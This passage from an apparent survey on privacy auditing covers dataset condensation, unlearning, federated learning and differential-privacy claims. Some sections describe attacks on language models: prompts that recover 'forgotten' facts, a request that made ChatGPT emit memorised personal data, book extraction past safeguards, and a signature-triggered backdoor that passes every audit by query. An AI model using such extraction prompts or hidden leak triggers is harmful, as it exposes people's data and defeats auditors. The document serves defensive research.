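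*Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) compared a condensation method called distribution matching with training on a random 1% of the data. An attacker guessed whether records had been used, and the paper reported the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which the accuracy of the guesses exceeds 50%. The advantage was 92.8% for the random subset and about 1.1% for distribution matching. *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* (Carlini, Feldman and Nasr, 2022) showed that these figures came from different tests. For distribution matching, the attacker had to guess about every record in the original data, but for the random subset, only about the records in the subset and an equal number of others.

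The subset test is much easier for the attacker, because half of the records in it were used to train the model. In the full test, almost all the original records left no trace in the model, so no attack could have an advantage above 2%. When Carlini and colleagues gave the random subset the full test, the advantage was 1.6%. The margin of error for distribution matching was 1.2 points, so the experiment does not show that condensing the data protects it any better than discarding 99% of it. Dong and colleagues had mentioned that the settings differed. When they ran the subset test on a version of their method that starts from real images, it did no better than the random subset.

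Training on the condensed data also reduced accuracy. The resulting models scored 59% on CIFAR-10, while the best ordinary models score above 96%. Published DP-SGD models scored 64% and 66% with an epsilon of 2, and attacks on them had an advantage below 0.8%. Carlini and colleagues also used DP-SGD to train the same small network that Dong and colleagues had used. At an epsilon of 8, it scored 61%, with an attack advantage of 2.8%. That advantage is higher than the one for condensation, though the margins of error overlap, so the claim that DP-SGD is better in every respect depends on the published models.

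Dong and colleagues converted their attack results into an "empirical" epsilon of 2.3 and presented it as a measure of protection. An attack can give only a lower bound on epsilon, and theirs did not establish one because they read a single ratio off the attack's ROC curve without a confidence interval. Averaging over a dataset can also mislead. Carlini and colleagues point out that the ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate can be 1.22 over a whole dataset even when an identifiable tenth of it is completely exposed.

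To show how bad the worst case could be, they removed all but one image of one class from CIFAR-10, and made a second dataset that kept two. When the first dataset is condensed, all the artificial images of that class must come from a single photograph. By training a model on the condensed data and querying it on the photograph found only in the second dataset, they could tell every time which dataset had been condensed. The two datasets differ by one record, so a differentially private algorithm would have made them hard to distinguish.

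*Privacy for Free* also contained a privacy proof, which assumed that training picks a model at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the model's total loss rises. As Carlini and colleagues recognised, this procedure is the exponential mechanism, a standard differentially private algorithm, so the proof assumed the privacy it was supposed to establish.

Private data can also leak when a developer uses it only to choose which other examples to train on. *Curation Leaks* (2026) studies such systems. For one image-based selection method, it found canaries that an attacker could reliably detect in the private dataset. Canaries added little to attacks on TRAK, a gradient-based method, perhaps because TRAK averages each record's influence with that of thousands of others that the attacker cannot control. The paper's remedies include applying DP to the private dataset.

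The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still lists generated data and repeated distillation among the standard defences against membership inference. These methods may reduce leakage in some cases, but artificial-looking images are not evidence of reduced leakage.

### Models that are said to have forgotten

Companies sometimes make a privacy claim after training, such as when a company tells a person who asked for their data to be deleted that the data no longer affects its model. Retraining without the data would make this true, but it is very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative that modifies a trained model, or the way it answers, so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on the data. Researchers usually test unlearning by asking the model direct questions about the data and checking that it no longer answers them correctly.

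In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). They fine-tuned a language model with three billion parameters on TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, whom the model could not have learned about anywhere else.

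The team tried six unlearning methods. Two steer the model through its prompt without changing its weights, and these failed even the standard test once the model had to forget ten or more authors. The other four change the weights. After each had removed two authors (40 questions), they scored between 0.765 and 0.999, where 1 means the model behaves like one that never trained on those authors.

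Gupta and colleagues then attacked these four methods. A second language model wrote prompts in eight styles, such as role play, appeals to authority and multiple choice, and rewrote the ones that failed. A third model rated from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer each response revealed, and any rating above 0.2 counted as a recovery. The average recovery rates were 72.8%, 74.7%, 75.3% and 84.3%, compared with 87.5% for the same attack on the model before unlearning. So the figure in the news is for the weakest method, which lowered the rate by only 3.2 points.

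These numbers probably overstate how much information the attack recovered. A threshold of 0.2 is low, and when a person checked ten responses, they agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. In two of the other three, the model had made up a plausible but wrong answer that was counted as a leak. The experiment also compares the results with the original model but not with one that had never trained on the two authors. Such a model might sometimes pass the threshold by guessing, especially with repeated attempts, and its rate would show how much of the 72.8% was memory. The experiment covers only one small model and two invented authors, whose details the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning.

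Still, some recoveries were exact. Against the method that scored 0.999 on the standard test, a prompt claiming an academic purpose recovered one author's birthplace word for word. The same method had also done best on a score based on membership inference. A good score means only that one attack failed on average, so this result does not refute the argument that a model which resists membership inference also resists extraction.

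Translating the questions into seven other languages recovered much less. Only 33 of 1,116 answers, about 3%, shared enough words with the reference answer to count as recovered. German had the highest rate at 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had zero. The measure may partly explain these low rates, since a correct answer in Hindi shares no words with an English reference. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested three other model families and found that forgetting often carries over between closely related languages but can weaken substantially across distant languages and scripts. It also found that forgetting may carry over from one language to another but not in the other direction.

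HAMP hid a model's scores but left the leak in its labels. Unlearning can do the opposite, changing the model's answer but leaving the old one in the scores. A language model scores every possible next token, and the plain test checks only the one with the highest score. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the scores relevant to the missing information and recovered 97% of the postcodes that a model had supposedly forgotten. One unlearning method, NPO, resisted this attack better, but a wider search through the scores still found traces.

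That attack needs access to the scores, which many services don't provide, but other attacks need only a conversation. *Leak@k* (2026) points out that researchers usually test unlearning by taking the model's most likely answer, while chatbots normally choose among likely answers at random. It found that sensitive information came back after almost all existing unlearning methods when answers were chosen at random. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that for five methods, on most of the models tested, attackers recovered facts more easily through questions that take several steps of reasoning than through direct questions.

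Some attacks on unlearning prove less than they seem to. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that certain tests add a good deal of new information to the model, and so may reteach it what it had forgotten. They also find that results vary a lot from task to task. The criticism about new information applies less to the attacks by Gupta and colleagues, which change no weights and use prompts written by a model that had not been trained on the invented authors. But one of the eight prompt styles asks the model to continue a passage that already contains part of the target information, so the prompt could supply some of the answer.

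*Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that an outside auditor needs a test that works through a service's ordinary interface, covers the indirect ways deleted data can still influence answers, shows which of them remain, and uses few enough resources to run after every batch of deletions. Comparing the model with one retrained from scratch would be the most convincing check, but the purpose of unlearning is to avoid that retraining.

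Unlearning can also create a new leak. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses an unlearned model to identify whose information was removed, and then which questions the model no longer answers. On three benchmarks, it found 86%, 95% and 87% of the removed questions. A person who asks a company to delete their records may not want anyone to know the records existed, and the gap in the model's knowledge can reveal that.

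## Auditing systems already in use

Aerni and colleagues could test five defences because they trained their own copies of each and chose which images went into the training data. Someone outside a company cannot retrain the model behind its chatbot or phone software, or plant canaries in the training data, and rarely knows the settings or what the data contained. Without comparison models that never trained on a record, an outsider also cannot measure the false positive rate for that record. This problem underlies the dispute over whether an attack can prove that a company trained on somebody's work.

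The claim is also often a marketing sentence that no test result could contradict. The operator may replace the model or add a filter during the audit.

What an audit can establish depends on who carries it out.

| Auditor | Typical access | What the audit can show | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who queries a service | The service's answers | That the system leaks, by producing the leaked data | The total leakage, or its absence |
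| Outsider who has the software or weights | Code, settings or weights on a private machine | Whether the settings fit the claim, and what white-box attacks find | What the company's servers do, and how training went |
| Invited auditor | Whatever the company agrees to share, such as code and training logs | Whether the training program meets the assumptions of the proof | Anything the company withholds |
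| Operator | Everything, including the power to retrain | A lower bound on epsilon, from canaries | Independence, since outsiders must trust the report |

### Reading the software: Apple's privacy budget

In June 2016 Apple announced that it would collect some usage data under local differential privacy, in which the devices add the noise themselves, but it did not say what epsilon it used. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked out epsilon from the software on their own computers. They decompiled the program, traced it with a debugger, read its configuration files and database, and changed settings to see how its behaviour changed.

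When a user types an emoji or an unfamiliar word, Apple's software adds noise and stores the noisy record. Every 18 hours, a scheduled task selects some of these records and puts them in a report for Apple. Each record has an epsilon of 1 or 2, which is within the usual academic range. But one person sends many records, and the total epsilon can be as large as the sum of the epsilons for each record. A privacy budget limits this total. Apple's software kept a separate budget for each kind of data, counted in records, and replenished it every day.

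| Data | ε per record | Records added to the budget each day | ε permitted per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The settings therefore permitted an epsilon of 16 a day, at which one person's data can make an outcome up to about nine million times more likely. Unused budget carried over, so the permitted total after 30 days was 480, and the software had no lifetime limit. Actual use was lower. The real maximum was 6 a day on macOS 10.12.3, because app links did not yet work on macOS, and 14 a day on iOS 10.1.1.

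To guard against tampering, Apple's program used an epsilon of 1 if somebody edited the settings to give a record an epsilon above 2, and in effect kept that record out of the reports. But Apple could change the settings without telling anyone. Tang and colleagues found that the permitted daily privacy loss had risen by at least 29 in a test version of iOS 11.

The researchers did not carry out an attack in this study, and Apple had published no epsilon for them to refute. The daily sum is an upper limit on what Apple could learn and gives little indication of what it did learn. The researchers checked that the amount of noise matched the epsilon in the settings, but they could not confirm from the compiled code that the noise routines were correct.

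When *Wired* reported the study in September 2017, Apple disputed the total, saying the researchers had added up different kinds of data as if somebody could link them to one user. Apple said that it does not link them and that it discards identifiers such as IP addresses. Tang and colleagues had acknowledged that the reports carry no user or device identifiers, and suggested studying how much protection this adds. Apple's objection is reasonable as a description of its practice, but users would still have to trust what happens on Apple's servers, and randomising data on the device was meant to protect them even from Apple.

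Apple has since published the epsilon and the limit on reports for each feature, as the researchers asked, but the limits are still daily. For emoji, its overview of the technology gives an epsilon of 4 and one report a day, compared with an epsilon of 1 in macOS 10.12.3.

### Querying a live model: ChatGPT

A chatbot runs on its operator's servers, so outsiders can study only its answers. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, needed another way to recognise it. They assembled nine terabytes of public web text and counted an output as memorised if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with that collection. In news articles written after the text was collected, they found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, and they doubled that length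 to set the threshold.

ChatGPT looked about 50 times more private than any earlier model when researchers tested it with the attacks that had worked on those models. Only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to memorised passages, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the chat training. The researchers attributed the difference to alignment, the training stage that teaches a model to behave as a helpful assistant and refuse some requests.

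They then found an odd request that made the model abandon its conversational style and emit training data about 150 times as often. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses. They estimated that a determined attacker could recover about a gigabyte of training data, but they extrapolated that figure from a different model's behaviour.

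They also used the recovered text to evaluate the standard test for memorisation, which gives a model the start of a training passage and checks whether it continues correctly. On 1,000 of the longest recovered passages, ChatGPT completed 3.5% exactly and another 4% almost exactly. The test missed more than nine in ten passages that the model had reproduced word for word.

The attack refuted a conclusion that anyone might have drawn from the earlier tests. It was not strictly a break, because OpenAI had offered no formal privacy guarantee.

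According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, their account for general readers, the researchers noticed the odd behaviour on July 11, 2023, and realised on July 31 that the output was training data. They sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published on November 28, after the customary 90-day disclosure period. In December, the technology news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT now flagged the request as a violation of its terms.

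That response stops one exploit, or way of taking advantage of a flaw, but does not fix the flaw. The model has still memorised text, because a filter on requests does not change its weights. The researchers therefore advise companies to test the model before alignment as well as the finished product, and to invite outside testers. By OpenAI's count, a hundred million people used ChatGPT each week, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had noticed how often it could emit training data.

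*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, describes two attacks that undo alignment and recover thousands of training examples from commercial models.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover copyrighted novels from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied without any attempt to bypass their safeguards, whereas GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers told the four companies on September 9. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems.

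Harry Potter is an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. A famous novel appears in many copies across the web, while a private person's address may appear once, so these rates are a poor guide to how much personal data the models would reveal. The results do show that safeguards on a model's output can fail while the text remains in its weights. The companies have since replaced all four models, and the figures may not apply to the newer ones.

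Outsiders also need to rule out that the model guessed well. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose comparing each suspected training passage with similar text that the model cannot have trained on. They tried this on OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, by asking it to finish Wikipedia passages. It produced the right ten-token ending for about 7.5% of the passages in its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages outside it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions would have been false positives.

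The comparison also shows a limit of auditing by query. For books in Llama 3.1 70B, a passage could count as memorised even if the model had only about one chance in 10^27 of producing it, because comparable unseen text was less likely still. Cooper and colleagues could detect this memorisation because they had the weights and could calculate the probability. An outsider who sees only a chatbot's answers could not extract such a passage with any realistic number of queries.

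### Federated learning

In federated learning, the participants, called clients, keep their data and send a server only their updates to a shared model. The server averages the updates and sends the new model to every client. Hospitals and phone makers can then correctly say that the data never leaves the building or the device. But the updates are calculated from the data, and since 2019 researchers have been reconstructing data from updates.

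The attacker may be a server that follows the rules but examines each update, a server that tampers with the model it sends out, or another client, who normally sees only the average. *TIGER* (2026), a study of recovering text from updates, points out that a server can reveal far more by altering the model, but that clients who can inspect the model may notice the tampering.

For images, the evidence conflicts. As described earlier, Huang and colleagues found in 2021 that the best attack relied on information that participants need not share. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, reviewed the attacks under practical conditions and judged the threat limited. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, used a more realistic setting. They attacked modern image classifiers and, for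 the first time, systems that locate objects in pictures. They improved the attack and gave it the correct labels so that they would not mistake a weak attack for a strong defence. They conclude that reconstruction "appears improbable" in modern systems, even when an update comes from a single image.

That conclusion applies to a server that follows the rules and searches for an image whose update would match the one it received. Valadi and colleagues left out tampering servers, attackers with a generative model of similar images, and attacks that calculate the images directly from the update, which usually require tampering. Their design is careful, but most of the team works at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that sells federated learning software and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

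In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) report an attack that calculates the training images directly. A server that observed one round of training, without tampering, recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. They conclude that researchers have underestimated the leakage.

The results are compatible because the attacks work differently. Direct calculation exploits particular structures in a network, so success on one design may not carry over to another. That attack also used the simplest form of federated learning, in which a client sends the gradient from a single batch. Many real systems let each client train for several steps before sending an update, which makes the training data harder to recover. An operator has to test the network and training procedure it actually uses, because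 citing either paper is not enough.

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) showed that an ordinary client can recover other clients' sentences. The client receives the model before and after each round, works out the average update from the difference, and subtracts its own contribution to get the average of everyone else's updates. The attack finds some sentences that fit this average, removes their effect, and searches again for sentences they had hidden.

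In one test, four clients each trained on 32 short movie reviews. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and repeating the process brought the total to 100. In a smaller test, on 32 emails cut to at most 48 tokens, the attack recovered every email. The paper's main claim is that the attack can recover exact sentences from updates that mix more tokens than the model's hidden dimension, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Earlier attacks recovered no exact sentences from such updates, while the new attack recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences when the tokens outnumbered the hidden dimension by up to four to one.

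The settings favour the attacker in several ways. The full attack works on one family of language models, which includes Pythia and GPT-J, and a reduced version is less precise on others. Recovery fell to about 40% with 512 sentences and approached zero as the researchers added more. The headline precision of 100% also depends on length. On emails of up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences the attack reported as recovered were wrong. A phone keyboard model that averages updates from hundreds of phones looks fairly safe from this method, much safer than a model that a handful of clinics fine-tune on short notes.

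Some systems encrypt individual updates so that the server sees only their sum, but this does not stop the attack, because the attacking client uses only the average that every client receives. Clipping the updates made no difference either, and the attack still recovered 100 of 128 sentences. Adding noise reduced recovery to zero at every level tested, but Shrikanth and colleagues built the attack for updates without noise, so the experiment does not show how much noise would stop an attack designed to tolerate it. A DP guarantee would establish how much noise is enough against any attack.

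### Operators' own audits

Operators have access to their systems that outsiders lack, and some have built auditing tools that use it. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit of the same name, released by Meta. The toolkit includes LiRA and several other membership inference attacks, extraction attacks on language models, and a method for auditing with one training run. Its main output is an "empirical epsilon", calculated from an attack's true and false positive rates.

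In the worked example, the team trained eight image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, attacked one of them and used the other seven as shadow models. LiRA gave an empirical epsilon of 2.37, and its offline version, which needs less compute, gave 1.11. Both attacks targeted the same model, so the more than twofold difference comes entirely from the attack.

An ordinary audit fixes the threshold in advance and reports a cautious lower bound on epsilon. PrivacyGuard's standard analysis instead calculates a range for epsilon at each of several hundred thresholds and reports the highest upper end. With another attack, called RMIA, the range at one threshold ran from −0.75 to 1.76. An ordinary audit would conclude from this range that it had found no leak, while PrivacyGuard's rule would take 1.76. Taking the higher figure is sensible for an internal warning system because it errs towards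 reporting risk. But that figure is not a lower bound on epsilon, nor is it an upper bound, since a better attack could exceed it.

Melis and colleagues present empirical epsilon as a practical safeguard, and they are right that it allows more accurate models than adding noise does. But a model trained without noise has no proved limit on what it leaks. If a company publishes an "epsilon" of 2, readers need to know whether it comes from a proof or from an attack.

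Google has published a privacy proof and a test for VaultGemma, its language model trained with DP from start to finish. The proven guarantee is an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of about one in nine billion. To test the model, the team gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorisation, exact or approximate, although every earlier Gemma model showed some. The protection lowers performance to about the level of GPT-2, a model of similar size from 2019.

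A similar test by outside researchers soon gave a different result. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of the same size and 10.9% for a Gemma model twice the size, both trained without DP.

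The guarantee still holds despite this, as Diwan and colleagues acknowledge. It protects a single sequence of 1,024 tokens and treats repeated sequences as separate records. Google's sampling could put one document into the training data up to seven times, and the limit on epsilon rises from 2 to 14 for seven identical sequences. The guarantee is of no use for text that appears on thousands of web pages. Google's test drew samples evenly from the data, so most of them probably appeared only once, and the protection is strongest for such sequences.

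The outsiders' test also had weaknesses, because they could not confirm which passages were in VaultGemma's training data and did not run a comparison with unseen text. But some completions are hard to explain by guessing, such as one in which the model supplied the second half of a long random-looking code. In 200 prompts for contact details, the model twice gave information that matched real people, but the outsiders do not treat this as evidence of memorisation.

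Both tests measured extraction, which can reveal a leak without testing the claimed epsilon of 2.0. Neither put a lower bound on epsilon, because neither compared training runs with and without a given record.

Operators who release synthetic text instead of a model need a different test, and *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* describes one. The auditor fine-tunes a model on data that includes canaries, uses it to generate synthetic text, trains a second model on that text and checks whether the second model shows traces of the canaries. In a 2026 engineering conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues presented Google's tools for auditing and deploying privately tuned models in the cloud.

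### Checking a published epsilon

Several large organisations now use differential privacy on real people's data. Annamalai and colleagues list the 2020 United States census, Google's next-word prediction models, Apple's system, and a synthetic dataset that Microsoft released with the United Nations migration agency. Most people affected will see at most a number describing the privacy guarantee, without code or an audit.

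They can still ask what the epsilon covers. *Pre-registered empirical privacy for DP model releases*, by James Dreben, argues that an epsilon means little without the protected unit, the definition of neighbouring datasets, the algorithm, the accounting method and what the total includes. The table applies such questions to VaultGemma, whose report is unusually open.

| Question | Why it matters | VaultGemma's answer |
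|---|---|---|
| What counts as one record? | Somebody with many records gets weaker protection than the number suggests | A sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a long document spans several records |
| How do neighbouring datasets differ? | Replacing a record can double the epsilon compared with removing it | By one blanked-out sequence |
| How did the program draw its batches? | The accounting may assume random draws that the program did not make | By a fixed-size version of Poisson sampling, with accounting to match |
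| Which stage of training does it cover? | Private fine-tuning leaves the earlier training data unprotected | All of the model's training |
| Over what period? | A daily budget has no fixed total | One training run |

The fourth question addresses a common confusion, in which a company calls a model private although the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. *VaultGemma* warns that such a model may already have memorised sensitive text from its original training.

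A reader with some expertise can sometimes recalculate the epsilon from the noise level, batch size, number of steps and dataset size. Google published most of these for VaultGemma. Dreben tried to fill in a standard disclosure form from the public materials. *VaultGemma receipt completion under the pre-registration proposal* reports that the formal claim was readable but that several details needed to check the accounting independently were missing.

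Recalculating would confirm the arithmetic, but not that the company's program added the noise. The faulty libraries and training code described earlier all came with plausible numbers. When the weights are public, outsiders can attack them, but they cannot add canaries to a training run that has finished. Researchers are working on cryptographic proofs that a company trained a model as it says, and on audits that work after training has finished. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) is an attempt at such an audit, which Dreben describes as an early step towards auditing with no access to training.

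Dreben proposes that developers publish their test protocol before they see the results. A company that tries several attacks and reports only the least successful one makes its model look safer than the evidence supports. Pre-registration would make this harder, but the company would still need to run a strong attack.

### What regulators accept as evidence

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, so a developer who can show that a model is anonymous avoids many legal duties. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, set out the test for anonymity in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training data must be insignificant,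 and so must the likelihood that ordinary queries would reveal such data. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The Board lists evidence that regulators may weigh, including how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether training used methods such as differential privacy, what the model's outputs can contain, and how well the model resisted membership inference, extraction and reconstruction attacks. Developers have to document all this, and a regulator who cannot confirm from the documents that the measures work may find that the developer has failed to show compliance. The Board sets no maximum epsilon or attack success rate, so each national regulator judges case by case. In July 2025 the CNIL, France's privacy regulator, published guidance on this analysis, in which it also expects developers to test their models with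 attacks.

Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning in a pilot project to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection reviewed the project and, based on its reading of the research, concluded that the model weights each provider shared might contain sensitive information, which another participant could recover by attacking the updates. It called such attacks difficult but possible. According to Valadi and colleagues, this conclusion led the providers not to extend the project.

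Most published attacks concern images or text, but the pilot used tables of patient data, so the regulator had little direct evidence about the pilot's system. Valadi and colleagues report that Swedish regulators have since grown more favourable to federated learning and increasingly treat it as a way to share data responsibly, provided someone has assessed the risks of the specific system.

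## What a failed attack shows

Regulators in the European Union may count a model's resistance to attacks as evidence that the model is anonymous. A developer who wants that evidence runs some attacks, finds that they do little better than guessing, and concludes that the model protects the people in its training data. The conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. The attack was about as strong as any that the threat model allows.
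2. It targeted the least protected records.
3. The measurement could have detected a leak.
4. The threat model matches how people will use the system.

### How the assumptions fail

An attack can be so weak that it fails against a system with no protection. Jagielski and colleagues trained models on clothing pictures with DP-SGD's clipping but none of its noise. A standard attack, which plants pictures with a small pattern in one corner, gave a lower bound on epsilon of at most 0.11. That attack relies on the planted pictures having large gradients, which clipping shrinks. They then designed an attack that finds the direction in which the weights vary least between training runs and plants records that push the model in that direction, where even a small push is noticeable. This attack reached the ceiling of 4.54 in the noise-free test described earlier.

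A failed attack does not rule out a better one. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) notes that provably optimal attacks are known only for restricted settings. An auditor can still make a failure more informative by designing the attack around the particular defence, publishing the code with a list of everything tried, and running the same attack with the defence switched off. If the attack reveals little leakage without the defence, its failure against the defended system is no evidence of privacy.

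The choice of records is also partly guesswork. Tramèr and colleagues write that their way of constructing the canary for backpropagation clipping had no theoretical justification, but it was good enough because the leak was large. If the leak had been smaller, all 25 images they tried might have failed even though some other image would have worked. An auditor can plant several kinds of canary and report the worst result instead of the average, but cannot try every record. A DP guarantee also applies to every possible dataset, and an audit usually tries only one or two.

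The third assumption fails when an audit is too small to detect a violation. An audit with 500 models of each kind cannot show an epsilon above about 4.5, so a program that claims an epsilon of 8 will pass whether or not it adds any noise. Before they start, auditors should calculate the largest epsilon they could show. They can also plant a known error, such as halving the noise, and check that the audit detects it.

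Some leaks are too rare for any practical audit to detect reliably. Suppose a program publishes all its training data once in every 100,000 runs, although its makers claim a delta of one in a million. An audit of 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of detecting the leak.

Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, proved a general limit of this kind. If an outsider can efficiently verify a privacy guarantee by running the algorithm, then there are two datasets that an attacker can efficiently tell apart by running it. Roughly, to catch a program that slightly violates the guarantee, a verifier must detect how its outputs differ between two datasets, and the outputs of a program that barely satisfies the guarantee differ almost as much. For values of epsilon and delta usually considered reasonable, verification would take an infeasible number of runs. Gilbert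 and McMillan conclude that either the verifier must accept a weak guarantee or the owner must give the verifier more information or access. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) adds that when delta is zero, no procedure is guaranteed to expose even a false claim. Audits can still refute particular false claims, and several have.

The fourth assumption can become false after the audit, for instance when a company publishes the weights of a model it had offered only as a chatbot. An auditor can simulate an adversary somewhat stronger than expected and repeat the audit whenever access to the model changes.

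A failed attack does not show that a system is private if its developer is dishonest. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* that a developer can build a service that passes every audit by query and still gives away its training data. The service checks whether part of each input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If it does, the service returns the training data, and otherwise it answers as a properly private model would. An auditor without the key cannot trigger the leak. The proof assumes only that nobody can forge the signatures, an assumption that secure websites also rely on.

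### Two statements about a failed audit

Two papers seem to disagree about what a failed audit means. Annamalai and colleagues write in their 2025 survey that if an auditor cannot refute a guarantee, programmers and clients "can be assured" that the program satisfies it, at a confidence level such as 95% or 99.999%. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2022 that if their chosen image had failed to expose backpropagation clipping, the failure "would not have confirmed the model's privacy", because a DP guarantee covers all such images.

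The disagreement is largely about what the confidence level measures. In an ordinary audit, 95% confidence means that a program whose claim is true has at most a 5% chance of failing. It does not mean that a program that passes has a 95% chance of being private, because that chance depends on how often the audit catches faulty programs, and a weak audit may rarely catch one. In one experiment described earlier, three older auditing methods passed a program with a claimed epsilon of 1.27 and a true epsilon of 2.17. Raising the confidence level to 99.999% would have made them even less likely to find the error.

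Annamalai and colleagues recognise the problem later in the survey. They note that an audit that approves every program would meet their basic definition of a correct audit, and that an audit that passes programs leaking twice the permitted amount is not much use for finding bugs. They therefore ask for tight audits, which they define as ones that never underestimate the true leakage. A pass from such an audit would justify the assurance they describe, but nobody can check that an audit is tight without already knowing the true leakage.

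Auditors call an audit tight when its lower bound comes close to the proved epsilon. If a program claims an epsilon of 8 and the audit's lower bound is 7.5, the attack can use nearly all the leakage that the proof allows, and a program with half the required noise would very probably have failed the audit. This is good evidence that clipping and noise work correctly in the code the audit ran, but the audit could still miss a fault that appears only with other data or in a part of the program it bypassed, such as the random choice of batches.

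Tramèr and colleagues are right about what follows from a failed attack alone. The survey's assurance needs evidence that the audit would have caught an error, and it covers only the kinds of error the audit could catch. A failed attack does support a narrower claim about how often that attack succeeds. If it never succeeds in 1,000 trials against a record, its success rate against that record is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In the conference slides *Auditing Privacy in Machine Learning*, Bellet (2025) accepts that known attacks may be enough for a "best effort" assessment under the GDPR, but warns that stronger ones could exist and that membership inference cannot prove a DP guarantee.

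### Why the lower bound falls short of the proved epsilon

Audits often give a lower bound well below the proved epsilon. In *Tight Auditing*, an attacker who saw only the finished model got a lower bound of about 1.6 when the proved epsilon was 8. This gap has three possible explanations, and more than one can be true.

| Explanation | What it means for people in the data | What would support it |
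|---|---|---|
| The attack is weak | The system may leak as much as the proof allows | A better attack raises the lower bound |
| The proof is loose | The system leaks less than the stated epsilon, even to the strongest adversary | A better proof gives a smaller epsilon for the same program |
| The real adversary is weaker than the one in the proof | They are safer than epsilon suggests, for as long as adversaries stay that weak | Audits with stronger adversaries give higher bounds |

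Loose proofs explained much of the gap in the early years of DP-SGD. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports that simple accounting gave accurate neural networks an epsilon above 10,000, and that the accountant of Abadi and colleagues brought it below 10 for the same algorithm. The guarantees of models already released therefore improved without any change to the models. The paper's own audit, described earlier, found a lower bound close to the proved value, so the proof cannot improve much unless it assumes a weaker adversary.

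Privacy proofs must still assume some of the adversary's powers, because DP has to protect people in unusual datasets too. Better proof techniques could remove the need to assume others, such as seeing every intermediate model. For some simpler models, a proof that assumes the adversary sees only the final model already gives a much smaller epsilon. A similar proof for neural networks would turn some of the apparent safety against ordinary attackers into a guarantee.

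When an attack fails, it is easy to misjudge whether the attack was weak or the attacker had too little access. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues found that seeing all the intermediate models was hardly better than seeing the last one. Two years later, *Tight Auditing* got far higher bounds from attackers who saw every step, because its attacks made better use of that access. Annamalai and De Cristofaro considerably raised the bounds for attackers who see only the finished model by choosing the starting weights. At least part of the gap between the two kinds of attacker was therefore also due to weak attacks.

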